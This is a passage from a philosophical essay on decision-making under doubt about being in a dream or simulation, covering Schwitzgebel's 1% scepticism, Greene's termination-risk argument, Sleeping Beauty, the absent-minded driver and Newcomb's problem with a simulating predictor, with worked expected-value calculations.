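In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that people should give about 1% of their credence to radically sceptical scenarios, in which much of what they ordinarily take for granted is false. He does not insist on the exact figure and would accept anything around 0.1% to 1%, give or take a factor of ten. The total covers several kinds of scenario, including simulations so small, brief or unstable that many everyday beliefs are wrong, but not large, stable simulations.

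Schwitzgebel starts with the chance that he is dreaming. He is about 99.9% confident that he is awake, because his experience seems more detailed and stable than a dream. But experts disagree about what dreams are like. He might give a 20% chance to being wrong about their general character and, if he is wrong, a 20% chance to often dreaming of ordinary days at the office. Together these give a 4% chance that he often has dreams like his present experience. Given that, he finds it hard to justify putting the chance that he is dreaming now as low as one in 100,000.

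His doubt about simulations also depends on three uncertain steps: the universe may contain many simulated people, he may be one of them, and his simulation may be small or unstable. He thinks a credence of about 0.1% in all three being true is reasonable. He gives roughly another 0.1% to cosmological possibilities, such as being a Boltzmann brain, and a little more to scenarios he has overlooked.

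Birch and Schwarz object that the case for being simulated undermines the evidence it relies on. Schwitzgebel replies that someone who learns about the outside world only through video feeds should not go on trusting them completely if they show evidence that they are unreliable. He grants that high confidence in one sceptical scenario may undermine itself, but thinks that a small doubt spread over several does not. His reply is a good reason to avoid a credence of zero. It gives much weaker support for choosing 0.1% over 0.001%, and he admits that nobody can assess these numbers rigorously.

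Schwitzgebel was deciding whether to read Borges in his garden or weed the flowerbed. Reading would be pleasant now, while weeding would be unpleasant now and worthwhile later, and he judged them equally good overall. Then he remembered that the world might be a dream or a brief simulation. He gave such scenarios a 1% probability and thought that, if one of them was true, there was a 50% chance that the later benefits would be lost.

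| | Value now | Value later | Total without doubt | Total with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.995 |
| Weeding | −1 | 4 | 3 | 2.980 |

He picked up the book. The doubt could decide his choice because the options were otherwise equal. If weeding had been ahead by as little as 0.02, he would still have chosen it.

A small doubt can also change a choice when acting on it risks little and might bring a large benefit. Walking across an empty campus after reading about dreams, Schwitzgebel leapt into the air in case he could fly. He put the chance that he was dreaming at 0.3%, the value of flying at 100 and the value of a failed leap while awake at −0.1. Assuming a 50% chance that a leap in a dream would succeed, leaping had an expected value of about 0.05, compared with −0.003 for walking on. If a colleague had been watching and that had lowered the value of a failed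 leap to −1, the expected value of leaping would have been about −0.85. Someone who suspects that she is simulated has no obvious equivalent of the leap, because no low-risk act is known to bring a large reward in a simulation.

A chance of being simulated leaves most choices unchanged, sometimes because the person can do nothing about the risk. On a turbulent night flight into New York, Schwitzgebel put his chance of dying in a crash at about one in a million. By his own reasoning, the chance that he was in a short simulation was about one in a thousand, and many such simulations would end soon, so he was at least ten times as likely to die that day because a simulation stopped as because the plane crashed. He sat still because he could do nothing about either risk.

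The doubt also affects how Schwitzgebel weighs his own interests against other people's, since some sceptical scenarios contain no one else. If he is 99.8% confident that a friend exists and was previously indifferent between a pleasure for himself and one for the friend, he should now slightly prefer his own. He finds this unwelcome, but points out that selfish goals such as money and a career often lie in the future, which he also doubts. If he is 99.5% confident that the future will come, a later gain of 100 for himself is worth 99.5, while an immediate benefit of 100 to the friend is worth 99.8. Doubts of this kind can therefore also favour generosity to a friend, although Hanson treats the possibility of being simulated as a reason to care less about others. Schwitzgebel sets aside much less likely scenarios with enormous rewards, partly because he sees no reason to expect them to favour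 one act over another.

### Testing for a simulation

In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage proposed looking for signs of a simulation in the spectrum of high-energy cosmic rays. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that such a test might lead simulators to end the world it was meant to investigate. His argument has four main premises:

1. If we live in an ancestor-simulation, it may well be a research project about how history would have gone under different conditions.
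2. If we discovered that we were simulated, our history could diverge so far from that of an unsimulated world that the results would be useless.
3. Simulators might then stop the simulation.
4. It is irrational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly improbable that it would destroy us.

Greene supports the first premise by comparing research with entertainment. One simulation of the First World War may be enough for someone who wants to experience it, but someone studying its causes needs a great many, with different starting conditions. Since people now use simulations for both purposes, he thinks we should not assume that we are more likely to be in one made for entertainment. He supports the third premise by noting that programmers now usually stop and restart a program that goes wrong instead of modifying it as it runs. Modifying a historical simulation might also make it irrelevant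 to the question being studied.

The fourth premise reflects how people treat other dangerous experiments. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, a safety group concluded that its collisions posed no threat. Greene says that if the group had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the work to continue. He compares testing for a simulation to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing a round of Russian roulette. If the gun doesn't fire, the player learns very little, and if it does, he dies before he can use the answer. We would also learn little from a simulation test that found nothing, because a simulation could produce any observation we might make.

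The sum behind this argument can be written out. Let d be the chance that the test reveals a simulation, K the value of finding out, t the chance that the simulators respond by stopping it, and L the loss if they do. If a negative result is worth B, the test has an expected value of roughly:

d(K − tL) + B

Someone who doubts that we are simulated will give d a low value, which shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor, so doubt alone does not make the test worthwhile. If B is zero, the test is worth running only when K is greater than tL. If the end of the world is a million times as bad as the discovery is good, t has to be below one in a million.

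A low d does help if the measurements are useful for something else. Suppose the discovery is worth 1 and the end of the world is a loss of 1,000,000. Let d be one in 100,000, as it is for someone who puts the chance of being simulated at 1% and the test's chance of detecting it at one in a thousand. If t is one in a thousand, the expected loss from termination is 0.01, so the test is justified if it also yields knowledge about cosmic rays worth more than that. The overall chance of disaster would be one in 100 million, a thousand times lower than the figure Greene uses for the collider. He treats the value of a negative result as negligible, which is reasonable for an experiment with no other purpose but not for every measurement that might reveal a simulation.

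Critics also dispute the second and third premises. They argue that people who learned they were simulated would mostly behave as before, since they would still face wars, epidemics and climate change, and many already believe that someone created the world. Even if the news changed history, simulators might want to see how, because a faulty experiment could produce the same belief in an unsimulated world. Simulators who suspected that they were simulated themselves would have another reason to watch, and might even stop worlds whose inhabitants seemed unlikely to make the discovery. These replies make termination less likely but do not rule it out. Greene himself makes an exception for simulations designed to study what happens when people find out.

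Greene also considers the hope that simulators would reward us when they stopped the simulation, perhaps by moving us to a paradise. He thinks a reward might in principle justify a test, but regards the idea as speculative theology until there is evidence for it. Another objection is that ending one simulation would matter less than destroying an unsimulated world, because sentient life would still exist elsewhere. Greene replies that many cosmologists expect life elsewhere even if our world is unsimulated, and nobody thinks this makes our destruction acceptable.

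He thinks arguing about simulations is safer than testing for them, because philosophers in an unsimulated world would argue in the same way. His worry therefore differs from Hanson's remark that a simulation might end if belief in being simulated became widespread.

Greene sees a further danger in our running ancestor-simulations. The original computer would have to support every simulation inside a simulation, and the simplest way to keep demand for computing power from growing without limit is to end any world that starts running its own simulations. Thomas quotes the writer Jenkins, who concludes from a similar argument that planning beyond the arrival of this technology would be "futile". That would follow for someone certain that the world would end then, but if Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance of it, her longer plans keep 95% of their value.

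### Whether a simulated life is worth less

Greene's argument assumes that a simulated world is worth preserving. Chalmers defends that assumption in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, where he is tempted by the view that a simulated life is roughly as good as an unsimulated one if the two worlds have the same structure and corresponding minds. He says "roughly" because an unsimulated world might have some extra value from nature or from being fundamental. If Ruth's friendships and achievements are real in both worlds, and the worlds last equally long, each of her options is worth about the same in either world, and p cancels as it did in the pension example.

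The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulators might build worlds in which only one person is conscious, since this could take fewer resources or be kinder. Chalmers agrees that such a life would be very bad, and that the possibility may give each of us some reason to hope that we are not simulated.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, thinks that even a large, stable simulation would be worse than an unsimulated world. Its creators could presumably have prevented the Holocaust or cured painful childhood diseases, and their failure to do so looks like cruelty or indifference. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that this is the old problem of evil applied to simulators. An imperfect creator might give us more to fear, such as a sudden end, and more to hope for, such as an afterlife. The simulators' past cruelty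 makes no difference to whether Ruth should save or travel, because it lowers the value of her simulated life equally either way.

The size of the simulation could make a difference. Schwitzgebel argues that, whatever credence we give to being simulated, a substantial part of it, perhaps 10%, 50% or 90%, should go to simulations too small or brief to contain much of what we care about. Such a simulation might include only one city, or have begun this morning with false memories and fossils already in place. Chalmers had argued in an earlier book that large simulations are simpler, since one can set up a few laws of nature and let them run. Schwitzgebel answers that a planet also has far more people and objects to simulate than a city, and we cannot tell which would be easier.

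Chalmers doubts that a simulation could cover only one city. Suppose he is in a simulation of New York and remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. Whatever produced Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation would have to be nearly as detailed as a full simulation of him. The same is true of everyone else New Yorkers deal with, and of the people those people talk about, until the simulation covers most of the Earth. Simulators could avoid some of this by altering people's memories whenever they noticed a mistake, as Schwitzgebel suggests, but Chalmers treats such mind control as a separate sceptical problem.

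Tiny simulations, such as one person thinking in a room for a few minutes, would need far fewer resources, but each would contain very few people. If there were a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, the large ones would still contain a thousand times as many people in total. Chalmers uses the same calculation to argue that worlds with only one conscious inhabitant are less of a threat than they seem.

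Schwitzgebel accepts that numbers of people matter but thinks the resources needed to run a simulation may matter more, since we rarely simulate billions of individuals but run small simulations all the time. Chalmers replies that he has already allowed for resources by assuming a million small simulations for each large one. He is right that they should not be counted twice, but the million is only an illustration. If there were a trillion tiny simulations for every large one, the tiny ones would contain a thousand times as many people. He remains tentative and thinks that if we are simulated at all, there is at least a one in ten chance that the simulation is small.

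Ruth can apply these figures to her choice between 100 now and 110 later. Large simulations, as Schwitzgebel defines them, have a reasonably long future, so the chance of being in a small one is a rough upper limit on q. Schwitzgebel puts the chance of being simulated at about 1% at most, so even if 90% of that goes to small simulations, q is no more than about 0.9%. Chalmers's figures, 25% for being simulated and one in ten for a simulation being small, give 2.5%, although he offers both as minimums. In either case, Ruth should wait for the 110. She should take the 100 if she thinks there is a 25% chance that she is simulated and, if so, an even chance that the simulation is small and ends before the payment arrives, since q is then 12.5%.

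## Choosing when several copies of you face the same choice

Ruth's choice between 100 now and 110 later affected only one person's payments. If her world also contains exact copies of her, they have the same memories and face the same offer, so they will presumably decide as she does. The number of copies can then matter in two ways. Ruth may become more confident that she is in a world with many copies, since more of the people she might be live in such worlds. She may also give more weight to the payoffs in those worlds, since several people there will make the same choice. Either adjustment can be reasonable, but someone who makes both counts the same copies twice and may accept a bet she knew beforehand was bad.

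Philosophers have mostly studied this problem using a person who forgets rather than a person with copies. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as the same kind of problem, in which one agent acts at several points without knowing which one she has reached. One of its examples is an AI agent that someone simulates to check that it will act trustworthily in the real world.

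### Halfing and thirding

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga introduced to philosophers in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, and every awakening feels the same. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

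Elga's answer is one third. By his indifference principle, Monday and Tuesday deserve equal credence if the coin landed tails. Suppose she learns that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until that night to toss it. Her credence in heads should then be one half, because the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as likely as "tails and Monday", which makes all three possibilities equally likely.

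David Lewis argues that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up and so learns nothing new about the coin. She divides the other half between the two tails awakenings. Oddly, his view implies that if she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. Later halfers, including Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham, avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2 after she learns the day. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams before the researchers wake her. Ackermans then argues, from principles Lewis's followers accept, that her credence in heads is 1/2 in the dream and lower once she knows that they have woken her.

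Both answers generalize to any number of copies. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, starts from the credence P(W) that a person would give each possible world if she ignored the question of where in it she is. Halfing keeps those credences. Thirding multiplies each one by N(W), the number of positions in that world that she might occupy, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

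credence in W = N(W)·P(W) / (sum of N·P over all worlds)

Suppose Ruth uses the same P(W) as before, with 4% for fully simulated worlds, 12% for worlds with one copy of her, and 84% for worlds where she is unsimulated and has no copy. Halfing then gives her usual 10% credence in being simulated. Thirding doubles the 12% to 24%, so the weights add up to 112, and she is simulated in 4 + 12 = 16 of those 112 parts. Her credence rises to about 14%, but she would still save for the pension.

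### A bet at every awakening

Suppose that at every awakening the researchers offer Beauty a bet that wins 10 if the coin landed tails and loses 15 if it landed heads. She cannot tell the awakenings apart, so assume that she will accept every time or refuse every time. On Sunday she can work out that accepting will win 20 in total on tails, because she will bet twice, and lose 15 on heads. The plan is worth:

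½ × 20 − ½ × 15 = +2.5

When she wakes up, a follower of CDT considers what accepting this one offer would cause. Her choice now has no effect on what she does at any other awakening, so accepting wins 10 on tails and loses 15 on heads. If she is a thirder, she gives tails a probability of ⅔, so accepting is worth ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 15 = +1.67, and she accepts. This is lower than 2.5 because it is the value of accepting once, and she wakes up 1.5 times on average (1.5 × 1.67 ≈ 2.5).

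A follower of EDT treats her acceptance as evidence that she also accepts at any other awakening, so she values tails at 20. If she is a halfer, accepting is worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 15 = +2.5, the same as on Sunday.

CDT with halfing leaves out the second tails bet. It gives tails no extra credence and no extra winnings, so accepting is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 15 = −2.5, and Beauty refuses a bet that she wanted on Sunday. EDT with thirding counts the second bet twice, in both the credence and the winnings, and values accepting at ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 15 = +8.33. Beauty still makes the right choice here, but she wouldn't if the loss on heads rose to 30. Accepting would then be worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = −5 in advance, but on waking she would value it at ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 30 = +3.33 and accept.

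| How Beauty evaluates accepting | Loss of 15 on heads | Loss of 30 on heads |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | +2.5 | −5 |
| CDT with thirding | +1.67 | −3.33 |
| EDT with halfing | +2.5 | −5 |
| CDT with halfing | −2.5 | −10 |
| EDT with thirding | +8.33 | +3.33 |

On tails, the second awakening adds one bet worth 10. Thirding counts this bet by making tails twice as likely as heads, and EDT counts it by making tails worth 20 instead of 10. An evidential thirder does both, which gives tails the weight of four winning bets when there are only two. They will therefore risk losing up to 40 on heads, although the bet is bad if the loss exceeds 20.

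On Sunday she would have paid up to 5 to stop the researchers from making the offers she is now about to accept. Her preferences have not changed since then. Her credence in tails has, and she might reply that Sunday's calculation therefore no longer binds her, but she knew on Sunday that her credence would change.

The mistake grows with the number of copies. If tails meant 100 awakenings, accepting would win 1,000 on tails, so accepting would be a good plan for any loss below 1,000. An evidential thirder would multiply by 100 twice and accept any loss below 100,000. This matters for simulations because people who take the idea of being simulated seriously often suppose there are a great many simulations.

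### Which credence rule goes with which decision theory

Philosophers have tried to settle the dispute about Beauty's credence with Dutch books, sets of bets that a person would accept one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At every awakening, he offers another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer thinks each bet is fair, so a tiny bonus would make her accept it. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 in either case.

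A bookie who knew what day it was could exploit anyone, so Hitchcock's bookie sleeps, wakes and loses his memory just as Beauty does. He therefore has to offer the second bet at every awakening. Halpern's proposed Dutch book against thirders fails because it doesn't meet this requirement. Its Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and its later bet loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. Beauty is sure to lose 5 if she accepts both bets and the bookie offers the later one only on Monday. But if she knows that he will do this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If he makes the offer at every awakening, she gains 5 overall on tails.

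Hitchcock thought his Dutch book supported thirding. Frank Arntzenius, who had anticipated a version of it in 2002, pointed out that it works only against halfers who follow CDT. An evidential halfer's credence in heads is one half, but she expects to make the later bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she values it at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and turns it down.

Briggs also constructs a Dutch book against evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take one that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. An evidential thirder values the second bet at ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0, so again a small bonus is enough to make her accept it. On heads, she wins 15 and loses 20, and on tails she loses 15 and wins 5 twice, so she loses 5 either way.

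Briggs also proves that the two remaining pairings are safe from Dutch books. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer accept the same bets. If X(W) is what a single acceptance pays in world W, both accept when the sum of N(W)·P(W)·X(W) is positive. For the causal thirder, the factor N comes from her credences, and for the evidential halfer, it comes from her payoffs. A causal halfer's sum leaves out N, and an evidential thirder's sum contains N squared.

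Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Beauty can use this argument to choose her credence only if she already knows which decision theory is right. The argument also assumes that she is certain to bet the same way whenever her situation feels the same, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about what she is betting on. The second assumption is harder to accept for simulations, since a person's choices might be evidence about whether anyone is simulating her.

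Evidential halfing has a further weakness when the awakenings are not exactly alike. Suppose the researchers use a red room on one day and a blue room on the other, and toss a second fair coin to decide the order. There are four equally likely arrangements. If Beauty wakes in a red room, she can rule out only the one in which the first coin landed heads and Monday's room was blue. The first coin landed tails in two of the remaining three, so a halfer who updates on having woken in a red room at some point gives tails a credence of 2/3. She would have done the same in a blue room. Briggs thinks halfing's sensitivity to such irrelevant details is a reason to prefer thirding, whatever one thinks about bets.

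The colour also affects her betting. If Beauty follows EDT and regards accepting in a red room as evidence that she also accepts in a blue one, she still counts 20 for tails. With a loss of 30 on heads, accepting seems to be worth ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 30 = +3.33, so she makes the evidential thirder's mistake even though she follows the halfer's rule. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, argues that in a variant of the problem evidential decision theorists are vulnerable to a Dutch book whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that an act can be evidence about what one would do with different but symmetric information. An evidential decision theorist will find that hard to deny, because the colour of a wall gives Beauty no reason to bet differently. Ruth and her simulated counterparts might differ in details as small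 as the crack in her kitchen ceiling, so evidential halfing is less safe for her than the original problem suggests.

### The absent-minded driver

Beauty wakes just as often whether or not she bets, but in another problem a person's choices affect how often he has to choose. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

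If he plans to exit whenever he can, he gets 0, and if he plans to keep going, he gets 1. He does better by leaving the matter to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues at any exit he reaches. To get home he must continue once and then exit, which has a probability of p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with a probability of p². The plan is worth:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

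Suppose he has adopted this plan and comes to an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so over many trips, three fifths of the exits he reaches would be first exits. Thirding therefore gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit and 2/5 that he is at the second. Under CDT, he compares his options assuming he will follow the plan if he has to choose again.

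- If he exits, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. This is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues from the first exit, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan, and in this sense CDT with thirding endorses it. Halfing gives him credences of 2/3 and 1/3 in being at the first and second exits, because it splits the probability of the trips where he passes the first exit evenly between the two exits. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a causal halfer would drop the plan and continue.

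He could also use the thirder's credences but assume that whatever he now decides will apply at the next exit too. This counts the second exit twice, once as a place where he may be now and once as a place where his current decision will take effect. With credences of 3/5 and 2/5, he would want to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only plan he would not want to change on reaching an exit is to continue with probability 4/9. Before he sets out, that plan has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

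Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox because the driver seems to have good reason to change his plan although he has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things. They found both assumptions about the next exit intuitively appealing and thought neither was always valid, but they had no doubt that the driver should commit himself to the best plan if he could. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the driver does have different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. The calculation with 8/5 on each side supports them, since a driver who treats the other exit as a separate decision never wants to change the best plan.

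### What the endorsement is worth

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this holds in general. If a plan is best in advance, then under CDT with thirding, no option is better than what the plan prescribes at any point where the person has to choose. Tewolde and colleagues explain why. Suppose the driver becomes slightly more likely to exit at every exit. To a close approximation, the plan's value rises by the gain a causal thirder sees in exiting once, multiplied by the average number of exits he reaches. No such adjustment improves the best plan, so a causal thirder won't see a gain from any single departure either.

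The result holds only for someone who can randomize. If the driver cannot, his best plan is to keep going, which is worth 1. But on reaching an exit, he would have credence 1/2 that it was the first and 1/2 that it was the second, so he would value exiting at ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. If he followed CDT with thirding, he would therefore abandon the plan. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the result in terms of CDT and thirding, and also notes that this form of CDT works badly without randomization.

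The converse of the result is false, because CDT with thirding can also endorse plans that are far from the best. Suppose the researchers are certain to wake Beauty twice, and each time she presses one of two buttons. She gets 10 if she presses green both times, 4 if she presses yellow both times, and nothing if she presses one of each. Her best plan is to press green. But if she plans to press yellow, a causal thirder assumes that she presses yellow at the other awakening, so she sticks with yellow because switching to green now would leave her with nothing. CDT with thirding even endorses pressing green with probability 2/7, which has an expected payoff of about 2.86, the lowest of any plan.

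EDT with halfing rejects yellow here because it compares pressing yellow twice with pressing green twice. It is also more selective in general, since CDT with thirding endorses every plan that EDT with halfing does, and sometimes others. Both always endorse the best plan. But EDT with halfing can still endorse an inferior plan when someone faces two different kinds of decision and would have to change both at once to do better. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which it endorses a plan worth 1, although the best is worth 5/4. CDT with thirding endorses that plan too, along with one worth 0.

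Beauty's original bet does not have this problem, because the amount each awakening adds to the total does not depend on what happens at the other. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that in additive problems like this one, a causal thirder always maximizes her overall expected payout, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. The paper responds to a more complex game designed by the philosopher James Shaw, who argues that a thirder decides wrongly in it under either decision theory.

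One could avoid all this by finding and following the best plan, but that can be hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that finding even a nearly best plan is in general as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Plans that CDT endorses are easier to look for, because a computer can search for them by improving a plan in small steps. Someone who finds such a plan should still compare it with others before trusting it, because it may give a poor result.

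### Settling the choice without settling the credence

A causal thirder and an evidential halfer disagree about how likely heads is but accept the same bets. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) proposes looking for the right decision directly, without settling the probabilities. He argues that a fully specified decision problem can be solved with a few principles about how an agent's decision is linked to the decisions of others in her position. He says his theory resembles EDT more than CDT but has different foundations, and describes it as a special case of updateless decision theory, which evaluates policies without using what the agent has learned about her situation.

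For Beauty, this means doing Sunday's calculation and acting on it. She accepts when the loss is 15 and refuses when it is 30, without needing to decide whether the probability of heads is a half or a third.

When there are copies, the problem must also specify whose winnings the decision-maker cares about. Beauty collects the winnings from both awakenings herself, but Ruth and her copy would be two people. Suppose a simulator tosses a fair coin and makes one exact simulated copy of Ruth if it lands tails. Every Ruth then gets Beauty's offer, to win 10 on tails or lose 15 on heads. If Ruth cares about the total that all Ruths receive, accepting is worth +2.5, as it was for Beauty. If she cares only about the original, accepting is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 15 = −2.5, and she should plan to refuse.

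She might instead care only about herself, whichever Ruth she is. A copy's winnings are worth nothing to her, even if her own choice is strong evidence that the copy wins too. CDT and EDT now agree that accepting gains her 10 on tails and costs her 15 on heads, so accepting is worth +1.67 if she is a thirder and −2.5 if she is a halfer. Planning in advance does not resolve this disagreement, because she would first have to decide how to combine the interests of the two people she might turn out to be. Adding them gives +2.5 and averaging them gives −2.5. Someone as selfish as Dr. Evil would therefore have to decide either which credence to hold or how much each copy counts before he could decide whether to bet.

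## Choosing when a predictor may be simulating you

A simulator might copy Ruth to find out what she will do and then use the result to decide what to offer her, whereas the researchers who woke Beauty had no interest in how she would bet. Some writers think the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the standard case over which CDT and EDT disagree, should be understood as such a simulator.

Ruth sees two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor examined her earlier. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and nothing if it predicted that she would two-box. It correctly predicts the choices of 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and nobody can change the contents now.

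Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so Ruth should one-box. Under CDT, the chance that the box is full is some number q that her choice cannot affect. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so she should two-box. EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance.

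### The argument that Ruth may be the prediction

Neal (2006) concludes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that a highly accurate predictor would have to measure a person's brain and simulate her thinking, because some people find the choice difficult and almost any memory or inclination might tip it. If the simulated person has experiences, Ruth cannot tell whether she is the real Ruth or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box, so one-boxing can cause the real Ruth to receive $1,000,000 without any influence running backwards in time.

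The computer scientist Aaronson arrived at the idea independently in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). He calls the prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably make it could also predict everything else about you. For example, while deciding, he might remember a summer camp, a patronizing counsellor and a hidden candy bar, count the letters in their names, and take one box because the total is odd. The predictor would have to follow that whole train of thought to predict his choice correctly.

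Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, he would advise Ruth to take both, and since she knows this, she should take both. Neal points out in a 2006 paper that if Ruth is simulated, the friend may not exist. If he is there and understands the situation, he will tell her to take one box.

Cooper and colleagues set out the sum for a follower of CDT. Let s be Ruth's credence that she is simulated. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real, so its advantage in dollars is:

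1,000,000·s − 1,000·(1 − s)

If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, the advantage of one-boxing is $499,500. It falls to zero when 1,001,000·s = 1,000, so the break-even credence is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Any higher credence makes one-boxing the better choice under CDT. Ruth doesn't need to know what the other Ruth does, because neither the gain nor the loss depends on it.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) applies EDT to the same case and finds an advantage of $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. For a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the causal figure, because EDT counts both choosers, just as it counted both of Beauty's bets.

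Both theories now recommend taking one box, so the case cannot show which is right. Neal thinks this weakens a popular argument for EDT. Many people find it obvious that one should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong, and they count this against CDT. But if such accuracy is only possible by simulation, CDT also recommends taking one box.

### Less accurate predictors and repeated simulations

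Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It might toss a fair coin, filling the box or leaving it empty at random on heads, and on tails simulating Ruth and filling the box only if the simulated Ruth one-boxes. It is right half the time on heads and always on tails. Judged in advance, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

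This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, because heads produces one chooser and tails produces two. Ruth's credence in being simulated is 1/4 under halfing and 1/3 under thirding. Both are far above 1/1001, so CDT recommends one-boxing, with an expected advantage of $249,250 under halfing and about $332,667 under thirding.

The choice of rule would matter if the transparent box held more. If it held $400,000, one-boxing would still be worth $750,000 in advance, and two-boxing would be worth $650,000. A causal thirder would expect to gain about $66,667 from one-boxing, and so would one-box. A causal halfer would expect to lose $50,000 from one-boxing (¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 400,000), and so would take both boxes.

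A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several of them and follow the majority. Neal shows that Ruth may then do best by randomizing her choice. Suppose there are three simulations, and the real and simulated choosers all randomize independently with the same probability. If only one simulated chooser two-boxes, the majority still one-boxes, so a small chance of two-boxing costs almost nothing and sometimes earns the real Ruth an extra $1,000. The best probability of two-boxing is about 1 in 6,000, which gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08.

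The eight-cent improvement is small, but it counts against one defence of one-boxing, that the real and simulated Ruth are one person who must always choose alike. The best plan works only because they sometimes choose differently. Ruth would also stick to the plan when she has to choose without knowing whether she is real. She gives 3/4 probability to being one of the simulations, but a simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree. At the best probability of one-boxing, her expected gain from one-boxing as a simulation exactly balances her expected loss from giving up $1,000 if she is real.

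### Whether the simulated chooser cares about the money

So far Ruth has counted the $1,000,000 as a gain even if she is the simulated chooser, who will never receive it. Neal (2006) makes this assumption openly, supposing that the simulated person sympathizes with the real one or always meant to give the money to a worthy cause. Aaronson stated it only when a commenter on his post objected that, in a simulated world, the contents of the boxes need not be settled before the choice. He answered that even a simulated chooser is assumed to want to maximize the real person's earnings.

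Dr. Evil, who does not care what happens to his duplicates, would not satisfy this condition. If the simulated Ruth is equally selfish, and the predictor switches her off once she has chosen, neither choice does anything for her. The advantage of one-boxing under CDT then changes sign:

| What Ruth cares about | If she is real | If she is simulated | Advantage at a credence of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
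| The real Ruth's money | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$499,500 |
| Only her own money | −$1,000 | 0 | −$500 |

A selfish follower of CDT should therefore take both boxes unless she is certain that she is simulated. This again differs from EDT, under which a selfish agent should still take one box because, if she is real, her choice is evidence that the box is full.

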